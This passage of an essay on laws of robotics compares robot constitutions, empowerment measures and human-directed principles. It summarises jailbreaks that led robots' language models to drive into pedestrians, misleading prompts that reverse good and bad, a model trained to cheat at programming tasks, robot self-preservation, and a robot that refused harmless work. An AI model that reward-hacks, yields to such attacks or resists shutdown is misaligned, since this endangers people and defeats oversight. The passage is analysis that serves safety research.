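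The benefit also depends on the model. On the injury questions, Asimov's Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A list of six generated rules raised Gemini's score to 94.7% and GPT-4 Turbo's to 93.2%. But people had labelled only 163 of these instructions, so a two-point change amounts to three or four answers.

The abstract of *SciFi-Benchmark* reports that constitutions raised agreement with people to 95.8%, and to 92.3% when the prompt misled the model. No single constitution achieved both. Asimov's Laws, after one amendment, scored 95.8% in normal use but 45.0% under the misleading prompt. The generated rules, after ten amendments, scored 91.5% in normal use and 92.3% under the misleading prompt.

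The fiction scores also come from the easier cases. Three people judged 264 possible answers to 51 questions, and the main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. That makes sense for a test that needs a right answer, but it leaves out the cases where people disagree about what a rule should mean, which are the ones Salge and Polani worried about.

In a live demonstration of the ASIMOV system, the model watched a video call and checked spoken instructions against a generated constitution. It allowed someone to cut a banana but objected to using the knife on a hand, citing the rule "I should avoid harming living things". On another occasion it refused to allow the banana to be cut because a different rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing. The researchers call the refusal to allow the banana to be cut a failure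 of common sense, but they don't call the egg objection an error, since people disagree about using animals for food.

The exact wording of a rule may matter less than the judgment the model applies to it. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) trained a small text model to cheat at programming tasks, which tends to make a model behave badly in other ways too. During training, the model also checked its answers against Asimov's Three Laws and learned to avoid those that failed. A larger model then rated its behaviour at 91 out of 100, against 85 without the check. Replacing the Laws with "what would Jesus do?" or with a question about what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do made a negligible difference. Kolář tested a chatbot rather than a robot, but the result suggests that the Laws worked mainly by prompting the model to use what it had already learned about right and wrong.

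### Attempts to mislead the model

A constitution that relies on the model's own sense of right and wrong is weak against anyone who can corrupt that sense. "Do what is best for humanity" scored 91.0% on the fiction questions in normal use, the same as Asimov's Laws, but only 44.4% when a misleading prompt reversed good and bad. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" should hold up much better, because a model can apply it without deciding whether leaving would be good. This is how the researchers explain why long, specific constitutions did best under the misleading prompt.

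The best constitution on the ASIMOV Benchmark is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. A constitution that long slows the robot down, and few people would read it closely enough to find the contradictions, which undermines one of the main reasons for writing rules in language. The 128 rules from fiction, before amendment, total about 17,000 characters and scored only slightly lower when the prompt misled the model.

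The misleading prompt was also a mild attack, because it told the model to keep following its constitution, which a real attacker would leave out. The researchers came closer to a real attack with seven driving scenes from RoboPAIR, an earlier project that had tricked robots' language models into ordering actions such as driving into pedestrians. They assumed that the trick had worked and asked a second model to check the resulting command. With Asimov's Laws and an added fourth law as its constitution, the second model caught five of the seven bad commands, and it caught all seven after five rounds of amendment. A second model with no constitution also caught all seven when prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the scene was real. Most of the protection seems to come from having a second check at all, and the test assumed that nobody had tampered with the checker.

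### From answering questions to moving a robot

Google has used this work in its own robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training one of its robot models on ASIMOV questions, so developers can use the material to train a model as well as to prompt it. A second version of the benchmark, released in September 2025, added video and questions about the physical limits of particular robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that models still did worse with images and video than with text, had trouble keeping to the limits of a given robot body, and lost accuracy when they had to be small or fast. A robot that has to catch a falling person needs to interpret what it sees, stay within its physical limits and respond quickly, all at once.

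The results from 2026 are mixed. In November, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can talk a robot's model out of its safeguards. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Google's figure of 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. Two months earlier, the group Robocurve gave three AI models control of real robot arms and asked them to do five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The article concludes that the machines need physical limits that don't depend on the model refusing.

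*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when they controlled the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model named in the summary, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home. But part of the 2017 objection still applies, because the models could read a rule about knives and children but did not reliably recognise when they were about to break it.

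### Ranking plans and proving the ranking

An older way of using Asimov's Laws, without language models, is for the designer to translate each law into a comparison between possible plans, which the robot's program uses to rank them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a system that they published with Bremner and Winfield in 2019, for a robot sharing a space with a person and some hazards. When the robot predicts that the person will walk toward a hazard, its planner proposes several points where it could step into the person's path. A simulator predicts the result of each, and a program called the governor ranks the options by the Laws.

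Suppose there are three such points. Two would keep the person equally far from the hazard, and the third would let the person get closer, so the First Law rules out the third. Nobody has given an order, so the Second Law doesn't distinguish between the remaining two. If one of them would put the robot in danger, the Third Law favours the other. The governor ranks the laws without giving them strengths, so it could not get stuck circling like Speedy. But this also means that a small gain in the person's safety outweighs any amount of damage to the robot.

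This approach is attractive because its designers can prove things about it. Dennis and Fisher used model checking, a technique that explores every possible run of a program. For any two plans, a law can favour the first, favour the second, or treat them as equal. Three plans make three pairs, so there are 27 combinations to check for the First Law alone. They verified that whenever the governor chose a plan that violated the Third Law, every other plan violated the First or the Second. A benchmark score can't give that kind of assurance. The proof covers only the ranking, though. It would still hold if the simulator mispredicted where the person was going, and it doesn't show that anyone should want Asimov's ranking. The designers also had to decide in advance that "harm" meant closeness to a hazard.

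Dennis and Fisher show how easily such decisions go wrong with the example of a smart home that did not evacuate people during a fire. They had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology under which, among other conditions, a bad effect may not be the means to a good one. Getting people out was worth 10 points, and having the lights on subtracted 1 point for the electricity. At night people could not find their way out without the lights, so a bad effect became the means to a good one, and the system ruled out the evacuation even though it would have scored a net 9 points.

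Every line of that program looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. They recommend checking a system against specific scenarios as well as checking its logic. In earlier work on an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing, they verified that it would choose a public road only when no empty field was available. Tests like this can find a loophole only in a scenario that somebody thought to include, and the process of amending robot constitutions has the same limit.

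### Microsoft's draft code

Companies now write ranked principles for AI models that have no robot bodies. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft runs to 37 pages and should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It applies to Microsoft's in-house models, and the company asked for public comments before using it in training.

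Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and it requires models to accept being shut down (THE Journal, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control," September 2026). Asimov put preventing harm first, so one of his robots could ignore an order to stop if stopping would let someone get hurt.

The draft also addresses loopholes by requiring a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The model still has to judge whether an unusual solution is a workaround or just a good idea, so the requirement still depends on interpretation.

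### Where no rule applies

The best reply from the empowerment side is that empowerment can guide the choice between actions the rules permit. The hospital robot breaks no rule by taking the narrow corridor toward the patient on crutches, so both routes would pass a constitution check. A robot guided by human empowerment would favour the wide corridor, even if nobody had thought about crutches.

The DeepMind system produces a violation score, which was 0% for cutting the banana and 92% for cutting the hand. The score measures the model's confidence that an action breaks a rule, so two permitted actions can both score close to zero even when one is much better for the person. General rules help a little. One generated constitution includes the instruction to "proactively identify and address potential issues", but the robot then has to decide which issues matter most.

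A supporter of written rules could answer that a language model can also compare the corridors if asked which is more considerate. It would probably choose well. But its answer would come from its training, and nobody could predict it by reading the constitution. With empowerment, an engineer can inspect the forward model and recompute the ranking, although the ranking will be wrong if the forward model is wrong about crutches.

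Rules and empowerment are compatible in principle. A robot could first discard every action that breaks a rule, then choose the remaining action that preserves the most human empowerment. This would fit Salge and Polani's view of empowerment as a secondary guide, and the designer could use a rule to protect the person's letters and the empowerment measure to deal with corridors. It would not help when every available action breaks some rule, and the designer would then need to rank the rules, as in Dennis and Fisher's governor.

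The main studies on each side don't test this combination or compare the approaches. The two DeepMind studies' tabulated results include no robot that maximises empowerment, and Salge and Polani simulated no robot that followed written rules. The results can't settle the matter indirectly either, because the benchmarks measure how often a model agrees with people about a described action, while the 2017 maps measure how many bits of control a person has depending on where the robot stands.

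## The case for placing the duties on people, and the reception in robot ethics

Robot constitutions and empowerment are both ways of guiding the robot. Some researchers think laws of robotics should instead bind the people who design, sell, own and operate robots.

In September 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to write rules for real robots. The group put five principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, reprinted them almost unchanged. In outline, they are:

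1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People are the responsible agents, and they should design and run robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, so their makers should use design processes that ensure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
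5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues share Salge and Polani's complaints about vague harms, ambiguous orders and loopholes in Asimov's Laws. But their main objection is that the Laws govern robots "as if they were people", when laws should apply to the humans who design and use robots. Empowerment doesn't meet this objection, because it also governs what the robot does.

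To make the fifth principle work, the group suggested a public register or a searchable online licence for each robot. It thought robots should be treated like cars, which must have a registered keeper in Britain, rather than like dogs, whose owners don't have to register. The British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporates the principles.

### Murphy and Woods on handing over control

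Robin Murphy, a rescue robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an automation safety expert at Ohio State University, proposed their own replacement for Asimov's Laws in a 2009 article. Ohio State described their laws as putting "the responsibility back on humans". Murphy announced the article in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the website of her research centre, CRASAR, and reported that the hate mail had already started.

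Murphy and Woods argue that Asimov assumed "functional morality", in which the robot can perceive and reason well enough to make moral decisions. They were more interested in "operational morality", which connects what a robot does to the decisions of the people who built it, bought it and sent it out. Their laws, paraphrased, are:

1. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards.
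2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to others and the first two laws are respected.

Only the first of the Murphy-Woods laws is addressed to people. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that the laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. That seems a little harsh, since Murphy and Woods treat the second and third laws as requirements for designers to meet, but the wording does suggest that assumption.

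The demand for smooth transfer of control comes from experience with automation. A robot that has to ask a distant operator before every move can't react to danger in time, so it needs to be able to do some things without asking. But if it runs itself until something goes wrong and then abruptly gives control to a person who hasn't been following events, that person may well fail too. Murphy and Woods want designers to work out in advance which situations call for control to pass from robot to person, and which from person to robot. Sometimes the machine should keep control, as when an aircraft's software stops a pilot from exceeding safe limits and there is no time to consult the pilot.

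Transfer empowerment can reflect whether a person is ready to take over from a robot, but only if the designer includes the person's attention in the model. Suppose an operator can steer the robot on the grid with five commands, and the horizon is three steps. The operator can bring the robot to any of 25 cells, so the transfer value is 4.64 bits. The basic calculation gives the same value if the operator was looking out of the window until the handover, because it includes everything the operator could do, whether or not they are ready to do it. If the forward model assumes that the operator spends the first two steps working out what is going on while the robot waits, only one command counts and the value falls to 2.32 bits.

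The designer also has to add the roles that Murphy and Woods care about. They say a robot might ignore a hacker completely, but in the formula, a hacker who knows the commands has as much transfer empowerment as the owner unless the designer excludes the hacker's actions.

### Anderson's objection to the Laws

Bartneck (2021) says in *The Laws Of Robotics*, a podcast on human-robot interaction, that journalists and policymakers often respond to talk of machine ethics by saying Asimov has already solved the problem. Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines ethical principles of their own, which Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish from ethics for the people who use machines. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson supports this project but thinks Asimov's Laws are the wrong principles for it.

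Anderson (2008), in *Asimov's “three laws of robotics” and machine metaethics*, argues that the Laws fail whether or not robots have moral standing, that is, whether or not their interests count for their own sake. Anderson and Anderson (2011) returned to the subject in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*. An earlier symposium version of the 2008 paper, also by Anderson and with the same title, sets out the argument through Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", about Andrew, a household robot who carves wood, earns money and wins his freedom in court, but still has to follow the Laws. Bullies order him to undress and take himself apart, and a human friend arrives just in time to save him. Andrew could not save himself because the Second Law made him obey and the First stopped him from defending himself in case he hurt the bullies.

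If a robot like Andrew has moral standing, the Laws make a slave of someone who has rights. Anderson goes through the tests philosophers have proposed for moral standing, including the capacity to suffer, self-consciousness and the ability to want one's freedom, and finds that Andrew passes most or all of them. She admits that it would be very hard to establish that a real robot passes any of them, because a sceptic could always say that somebody had programmed it to talk that way.

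Anderson argues that people should treat robots well even if robots have no moral standing. The argument is borrowed from Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals had no moral standing but that people should still treat them well, because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. This reasoning applies more strongly the more a robot resembles a person, yet the Laws allow people to do whatever they like to robots. This half of the argument depends on a factual claim about human psychology, which Anderson supports with Kant's reasoning and with the story, in which the bullies go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew. Neither is evidence of how real people behave after mistreating a robot.

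Empowerment would do better than the Laws in the scene with the bullies. If the robot took itself apart, its own empowerment and its transfer value would both fall to zero, while the bullies' options would stay about the same. The robot therefore has reason to refuse and walk away. It has no reason to object to insults, however, because they don't change its options.

Anderson also recommends starting with machines that only advise people, partly because people disagree about hard cases and an adviser can leave those to the user. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a program that Anderson helped create for hospitals. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, the program may advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, and the nurse is free to ignore the advice. An empowerment-driven robot whose horizon was long enough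 to include the illness would predict that the untreated patient will be able to do less, and it would act on that prediction without a nurse deciding whether to follow it. Boden and colleagues mention refusing treatment as part of a person's right to control their own life.

### Can a tool have a motive?

Salge and Polani say their proposal is very much in line with "the idea of robots as servants and companions" in the British principles. This is a generous reading, since Boden and colleagues call robots tools, products and artefacts. They mention companionship mainly to warn that a manufacturer could exploit it, for instance by claiming that a robot toy has needs that cost its owner money. Salge, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine that an empowered agent is "like an organism, it wants to survive".

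The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a manufacturer could use empowerment and still accept the principle that people answer for what the robot does. Nothing in the mathematics makes the robot a responsible agent. Its "wanting" is only a comparison of scores. A thermostat also has a target, and nobody holds it responsible for a cold house. Salge and Polani also explicitly exclude from their proposal the laws of Mark Tilden, a roboticist who treated robots as self-preserving life forms.

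Alan Winfield helped write the British principles, which dismiss Asimov's Laws as impractical fiction. He has also built robots that follow versions of the Laws. One of them, built with Dieter Vanderelst, predicts the consequences of its plans and drops those that would break a law. Winfield apparently sees no contradiction between giving a robot something like an ethical rule and holding people responsible for what it does.

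The two approaches conflict more seriously over self-preservation. Boden and colleagues write that "we will always value human safety over that of machines", and they deleted a phrase that would have let owners build self-defence into a robot, such as a taser against thieves. Salge and Polani decline to rank human empowerment strictly above the robot's own, because a robot can nearly always improve a person's options slightly, and under such a ranking it would never do anything else. In one game they discuss, a companion character under attack saves itself first and lets the player take minor damage. They argue that keeping a companion may be worth the loss of one life point. That may be true in a game, but a manufacturer who followed the British principles could hardly sell a robot that let someone's hand be injured to protect itself.

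Salge and Polani also conjecture that a robot that plans far enough ahead would only need to maximise human empowerment, and would look after itself because a broken robot can't help anyone later. Its self-preservation would then serve people, which would bring the proposal much closer to the British principles. It would also move the proposal further from Anderson, since a robot with moral standing would be protected only for as long as it was useful.

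Empowerment also raises a privacy problem, because the robot generally has to observe a person more closely to model them better. Boden and colleagues discuss a care robot that records a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital, and they say its designers must balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy. Empowerment gives the robot a reason to collect such data but no reason to stop, so the limit has to come from outside the formula.

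### Who answers for an injury

Salge and Polani don't discuss liability. Under the British principles, one or more people are always liable, and the harder problem is finding out which ones.

An incident from the game experiments shows how such an inquiry might go. Salge told Quanta that the companion would occasionally shoot the player it was supposed to help. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine and still do everything they could before, so the shot did not change the player's empowerment within the companion's short horizon. The researchers changed the game so that losing health also reduced the player's abilities, and the shooting stopped. Salge said a longer horizon could also have solved the problem.

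If a physical robot had injured someone for the same reason, the fault would lie in the forward model, and an investigator could find it by recalculating the scores. The designer chose the horizon, the human senses to include and the weight of each kind of empowerment, and might have to justify each choice. Murphy and Woods want robots to carry flight recorders. An empowerment-driven robot's recorder would need to store the predicted outcomes and their scores as well as the robot's movements.

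Nallur warns that one small typing mistake could reverse the priorities of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot. A misplaced minus sign in a robot designed around empowerment would likewise make it seek situations in which the person can do as little as possible.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the robot learns its forward model after the sale. Salge and Polani expect that such a robot would need "a suitably organized socialization process" to be safe around people, somewhat as a young animal does. An owner who neglected this or trained the robot badly would seem partly to blame. Boden and colleagues similarly suggest that a designer and a user could share the fault when a design problem and the user's modifications both contributed.

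Murphy and Woods reject the defence a manufacturer might offer that nobody could have foreseen what its robot would do. A particular disturbance may be unpredictable, but designers know that disturbances will happen and have to plan for them. The defence would come up often with empowerment, which Salge and Polani recommend precisely because it can produce responses that nobody prepared. On Murphy and Woods's view, a company that sells a robot able to improvise takes on responsibility for what the robot does.

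### What machine ethicists made of it

The proposal received little attention in two surveys of machine ethics from 2020. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases, followed up related work and selected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Salge and Polani's article is not among them or anywhere else in the references. Nallur's review of techniques covers rule-based governors, constraints, formal verification, learning from rewards and a system that combines several ethical theories, but not empowerment.

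Neither survey gives a reason for leaving the paper out, and the omission doesn't imply rejection. Two surveys are also a small sample of the field. The connection with Asimov can't have been the reason, because Tolmeijer and colleagues include several machines based on his Laws. One is a household robot by Van Dang and colleagues that scores its possible responses to a request against each Law, and may obey, refuse or propose an alternative.

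The selection criteria may explain this. Tolmeijer and colleagues included only papers that focused mainly on ethical behaviour and described systems explicitly sensitive to ethical variables. Salge and Polani say they do not offer a complete account of ethical behaviour, and their formula contains only actions, sensor readings and probabilities. They also published in the computational intelligence section of a robotics journal, which ethicists might not read.

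Whether empowerment counts as ethics depends on what one thinks makes a machine ethical. The philosopher James Moor, whose categories Tolmeijer and colleagues use, distinguishes implicit ethical agents, such as an autopilot designed to land passengers safely, from explicit ones, which have moral premises in their programming. An empowerment-driven robot looks like an implicit agent if "keep the person's options open" is merely a safety feature, and like an explicit one if it is a moral premise. Anderson's test is whether a machine can judge a dilemma it has never been given before. Empowerment would produce an answer to any dilemma the robot could model, but Anderson also wants the machine to follow an ideal ethical principle, and Salge and Polani never claim that empowerment is one.

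Empowerment would probably count as a form of consequentialism, since it evaluates actions by their results. It would be an unusual form, because consequentialists normally want to maximise well-being, and the empowerment formula would give a miserable person and a happy one the same score if they had equal options.

Nallur complains that rule-based machines cope badly with situations their designers did not anticipate. Salge and Polani set out to solve this problem, so the neglect of their work is somewhat ironic.

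The idea found more use among people who build systems. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had already built it into a game companion, and other researchers later applied versions of it to robot navigation and AI assistants. AI safety researchers have also taken it up, with more interest in its moral content. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) relate it to a measure of human power based on the goals a person could achieve.

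## The case for a different formal measure

Some researchers share Salge and Polani's aim of a robot that protects people's power to act, but think channel capacity is the wrong way to measure that power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that counts the goals a person could reach. They object that channel capacity does not account for what people might want, the mistakes they make, what they believe about the robot, and the social norms they follow.

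Heitzig and Potham's robot considers many goals a person might have and tries to keep them within reach. Like Salge and Polani's, it does not try to work out what the person wants at the moment. Heitzig and Potham think such guesses are unreliable, because people's goals change and the same behaviour can fit several goals. Researchers who work on "assistance games" take a different approach, in which a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them.

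### Four rooms and seven switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, one of whom is Heitzig, devised a case in which channel capacity gives a bad answer. A person stands in a hall with four rooms off it, and their only possible goals are to enter one of the rooms. The hall also has seven switches that do nothing useful. The robot can either open the doors and freeze the switches, or make the switches work and keep the doors shut.

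The person has three time steps. With the switches working, they can flip any one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the doors open, they can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's channel capacity would therefore shut the doors, and adding switches would increase the difference in capacity between the two options.

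To keep channel capacity from counting the switches, the designer could leave them out of the robot's model of what the person senses. That would mean deciding what the person might care about, which is close to writing a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends on this decision. If the designer counted every arrangement of the switches as a possible goal, the useless switches would score higher under their measure too.

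The two measures agree more often in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no option was useless. Their results imply that the measures rank about four in five pairs of states in the same order, so a robot's choice between two such states would still depend on the measure it used about one time in five.

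### From chances to bits

In Heitzig and Potham's framework, a goal is any condition of the world, such as "the window is open". The person need not be able to sense it, whereas channel capacity counts only outcomes the person can sense.

For each goal $g$, the robot estimates how capable the person is of reaching it from the present state $s$. The value is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if the situation ends without it. Otherwise the robot predicts how the person would behave if they were pursuing that goal, averages the values of the states that could come next, and multiplies by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

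$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s') \mid s, g\right].$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal the person is sure to reach in three steps has a value of 0.97, and one they have an even chance of reaching at the next step, and no chance after that, has a value of 0.495. The robot then raises each value to a power $z$, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^z.$$

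The exponent $z$ is greater than 1 and expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest $z = 2$, which makes a 50% chance of reaching a goal worth a quarter as much as certainty.

They prove that only a formula of this form meets the conditions they think a measure of power should satisfy. One condition is that power should add up across unrelated parts of life. Someone with 4 possible goals at work and 8 at home has 32 combinations, and the logarithm turns these into 2 + 3 = 5 bits. Another condition is that delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations ranks higher. The discounted chance has weaker support, since their conditions allow other formulas in its place and they chose the simplest.

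If a person can reach any of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty, the sum is $k$ and their goal-based power is $\log_2 k$ bits. Channel capacity gives the same value for $k$ outcomes that the person can reliably bring about. The measures differ when the outcomes are uncertain. In the table below, a person takes one step on the open grid and each of the five cells is a possible goal, with $z = 2$ and no discount.

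| What happens when the person moves | Channel capacity (bits) | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every move works | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| "North" and "south" each go either way at random | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| One move in five ends in a random wrong cell | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| The person always stays put | 0 | 0 |
| The person lands in a random cell | 0 | −2.32 |

Channel capacity does not distinguish someone who is stuck from someone who is moved at random. Goal-based power ranks the second person lower because they can't count on reaching any cell. Heitzig and Potham chose $z = 2$ partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, from 2.32 bits for complete control to −2.32 for complete chance.

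A preference for reliability is a value judgment. Suppose one drinks machine has a button for hot drinks, which gives tea or coffee at random, and a button for cold drinks, which gives water or juice at random. Another machine has one button for coffee and one for water. Channel capacity is 1 bit for both, because the drink always reveals which button the person pressed. Goal-based power is 0 bits for the random machine and 1 bit for the reliable one. Someone who wants coffee would agree with that ranking, but someone who wants tea would not, because only the random machine serves it.

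### How many options to offer

A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer a person as many distinguishable options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop adding options at some point, because it expects people to make more mistakes when they have more options.

They use a common model of imperfect choice in which a number $b$ represents the person's degree of rationality. If one option leads to the person's goal and the others don't, the person is $e^b$ times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one. For $b = 3$ that is about 20 times. With $k$ options, the chance of choosing correctly is

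$$p = \frac{e^b}{e^b + k - 1},$$

and the person's goal-based power is $\log_2(k\,p^z)$. Each extra option brings another goal within reach but makes every other goal a little harder to reach. The two effects balance when

$$k \approx \frac{e^b - 1}{z - 1}.$$

For $b = 3$ and $z = 2$, the best number of options is about 19.

| Options | Chance of choosing the intended one | Goal-based power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
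|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 9.97 |

The best menu on this measure is still rather confusing, since the person chooses the wrong option almost half the time. The exact number of options doesn't matter much, because 10 options and 36 options both score within 0.15 bits of the best. The estimate of $b$ matters much more. If it rises from 3 to 4, the best number of options rises to about 54, and if it falls to 1, the best number is 2. A robot that underestimated someone's $b$ could hide most of the options they were able to use, and they might never find out.

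### When to ask again

People also give orders they don't mean. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Before the person speaks, the robot must decide how many matching orders it will require. If the orders don't match, the process starts again. Each order takes one time step, and the discount factor is 0.99.

If the robot acts on a single order, it does what the person wanted 90% of the time, for a discounted value of 0.891. If it requires two matching orders, the person gets both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of attempts, the orders don't match and the process starts again. The robot eventually does the right thing 98.8% of the time, for a discounted value of 0.964. Requiring three matching orders raises the accuracy to 99.9%, but the extra delay lowers the value to 0.958. The robot therefore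 waits for two matching orders, so it asks for confirmation once.

For $n$ matching orders and an error rate $\varepsilon$, the discounted value is

$$C(n) = \frac{\gamma^n(1-\varepsilon)^n}{1-\gamma^n\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n-\varepsilon^n\right)}.$$

The number of orders the robot should ask for before acting rises with the person's error rate, then falls. With the same discount factor, the best number is one for a person who errs 1% of the time, two at 10% and three at 30%. At 50% it falls back to one, because the orders are then no better than coin tosses and repeating them only wastes time. The robot should also ask for fewer orders when the person is less patient. If each step of waiting reduces the value by a tenth, the robot should act on the first order even at a 10% error rate.

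The result is sensitive to details. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the theory, got three matching orders from the same numbers because it did not discount the time taken by the final, successful attempt. Both versions also assume a robot that considers only the person's present power. If the robot also considered later power and the action was irreversible, it would have a reason to ask more often, since waiting keeps both choices open. It would still obey in the end, because a person whose orders never take effect can't reach either goal.

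Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask. The person can issue either order and each has a different result, so the capacity is already 1 bit. Their argument is a little unfair, because a designer could treat the mistakes as noise between what the person intends and what they tell the robot. A single order would then carry 0.53 bits and the two-order procedure 0.90, so the robot would have a reason to ask. But this makes the person's intention the channel's input, whereas Salge and Polani use the person's action. The designer would also have to add a penalty for delay, or the robot would never stop asking.

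### Labelled buttons and the right side of the road

What a person can achieve with a robot also depends on what they know about it. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a robot that can do task A or task B and has two buttons. If the robot simply does A, the person is sure of only one goal and has 0 bits of goal-based power. If the robot secretly assigns a task to each button, the person has to guess, which gives them an even chance of achieving either goal and −1 bit of power. If the robot labels the buttons and sticks to the labels, a perfectly rational person can get either task done and has 1 bit.

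Channel capacity is 1 bit with or without the labels, as it was for the robot that consistently swapped north and south. People could learn what the buttons do by trial and error, as Salge and Polani expected them to do with gestures, but that would be dangerous when one of the two buttons starts a chainsaw.

Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result, which assumes that the robot can commit to a plan and that the person is perfectly rational and believes the robot. Under these assumptions, the robot does at least as well by announcing the plan it would have followed anyway as by announcing nothing or committing to a different plan. A real robot couldn't explain a complicated plan in full, but they suggest that a robot with only a few buttons could divide the person's possible goals into groups and label each button with the plan that best serves one group.

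Their robot would tend to follow social norms for a similar reason. It expects drivers to keep to the right and to assume that others will too, so it predicts that driving on the left would cause collisions that leave people able to reach fewer goals. Channel capacity covers everything the drivers could do, including swerving left to avoid the robot, so it may not reflect the danger that they won't expect to have to swerve.

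Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot would usually let people pause it but not destroy it. They extend the measure to groups by giving more weight to people with less power. Most of these predictions come from small mathematical models. In the only simulation, from 2025, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. The robot did not know which cell the person wanted to reach, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can be useful without knowing the person's goal. It isn't evidence that goal-based power is a better measure than channel capacity, because opening a locked door raises both.

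### Learning the Second and Third Laws from the First

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) keeps Asimov's Laws but expresses them mathematically. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its experience match its model of the world. The model describes how things ought to go for the agent, so in this theory the agent's expectations are treated as its preferences.

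On this view a person's well-being is the logarithm of the probability that their own model gives to what they experience, and harm is the negative of that number:

$$\text{harm} = -\log P(d),$$

where $d$ is the person's experience. With natural logarithms, an experience that the person's model gave a probability of one half has a harm of 0.7, and one that it gave a probability of one in a thousand has a harm of 6.9. This suits a broken leg better than a lottery win, which is just as unexpected. To handle the lottery win, the model would have to count what people hope for among the things they expect.

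Da Costa and colleagues build only the First Law into the robot, as a preference for futures in which people suffer little harm. The robot chooses the action with the lowest sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between the levels of harm the robot predicts and the levels it prefers. Ambiguity is how poorly the robot's observations would reflect how the person is doing, so keeping it low gives the robot a reason to ask questions when it may not understand the person. Heitzig and Potham's robot also asks questions, but it does so because the person may have made a mistake.

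The robot is supposed to learn the other two Laws from experience. Disobeying people causes harm by going against their expectations, which teaches the robot to obey. A broken robot cannot prevent harm, so it also learns to protect itself. Both habits serve the First Law, so the First Law should override them when they conflict with it, as Asimov intended. Salge and Polani's conjecture about a robot that maximises only human empowerment has the same structure.

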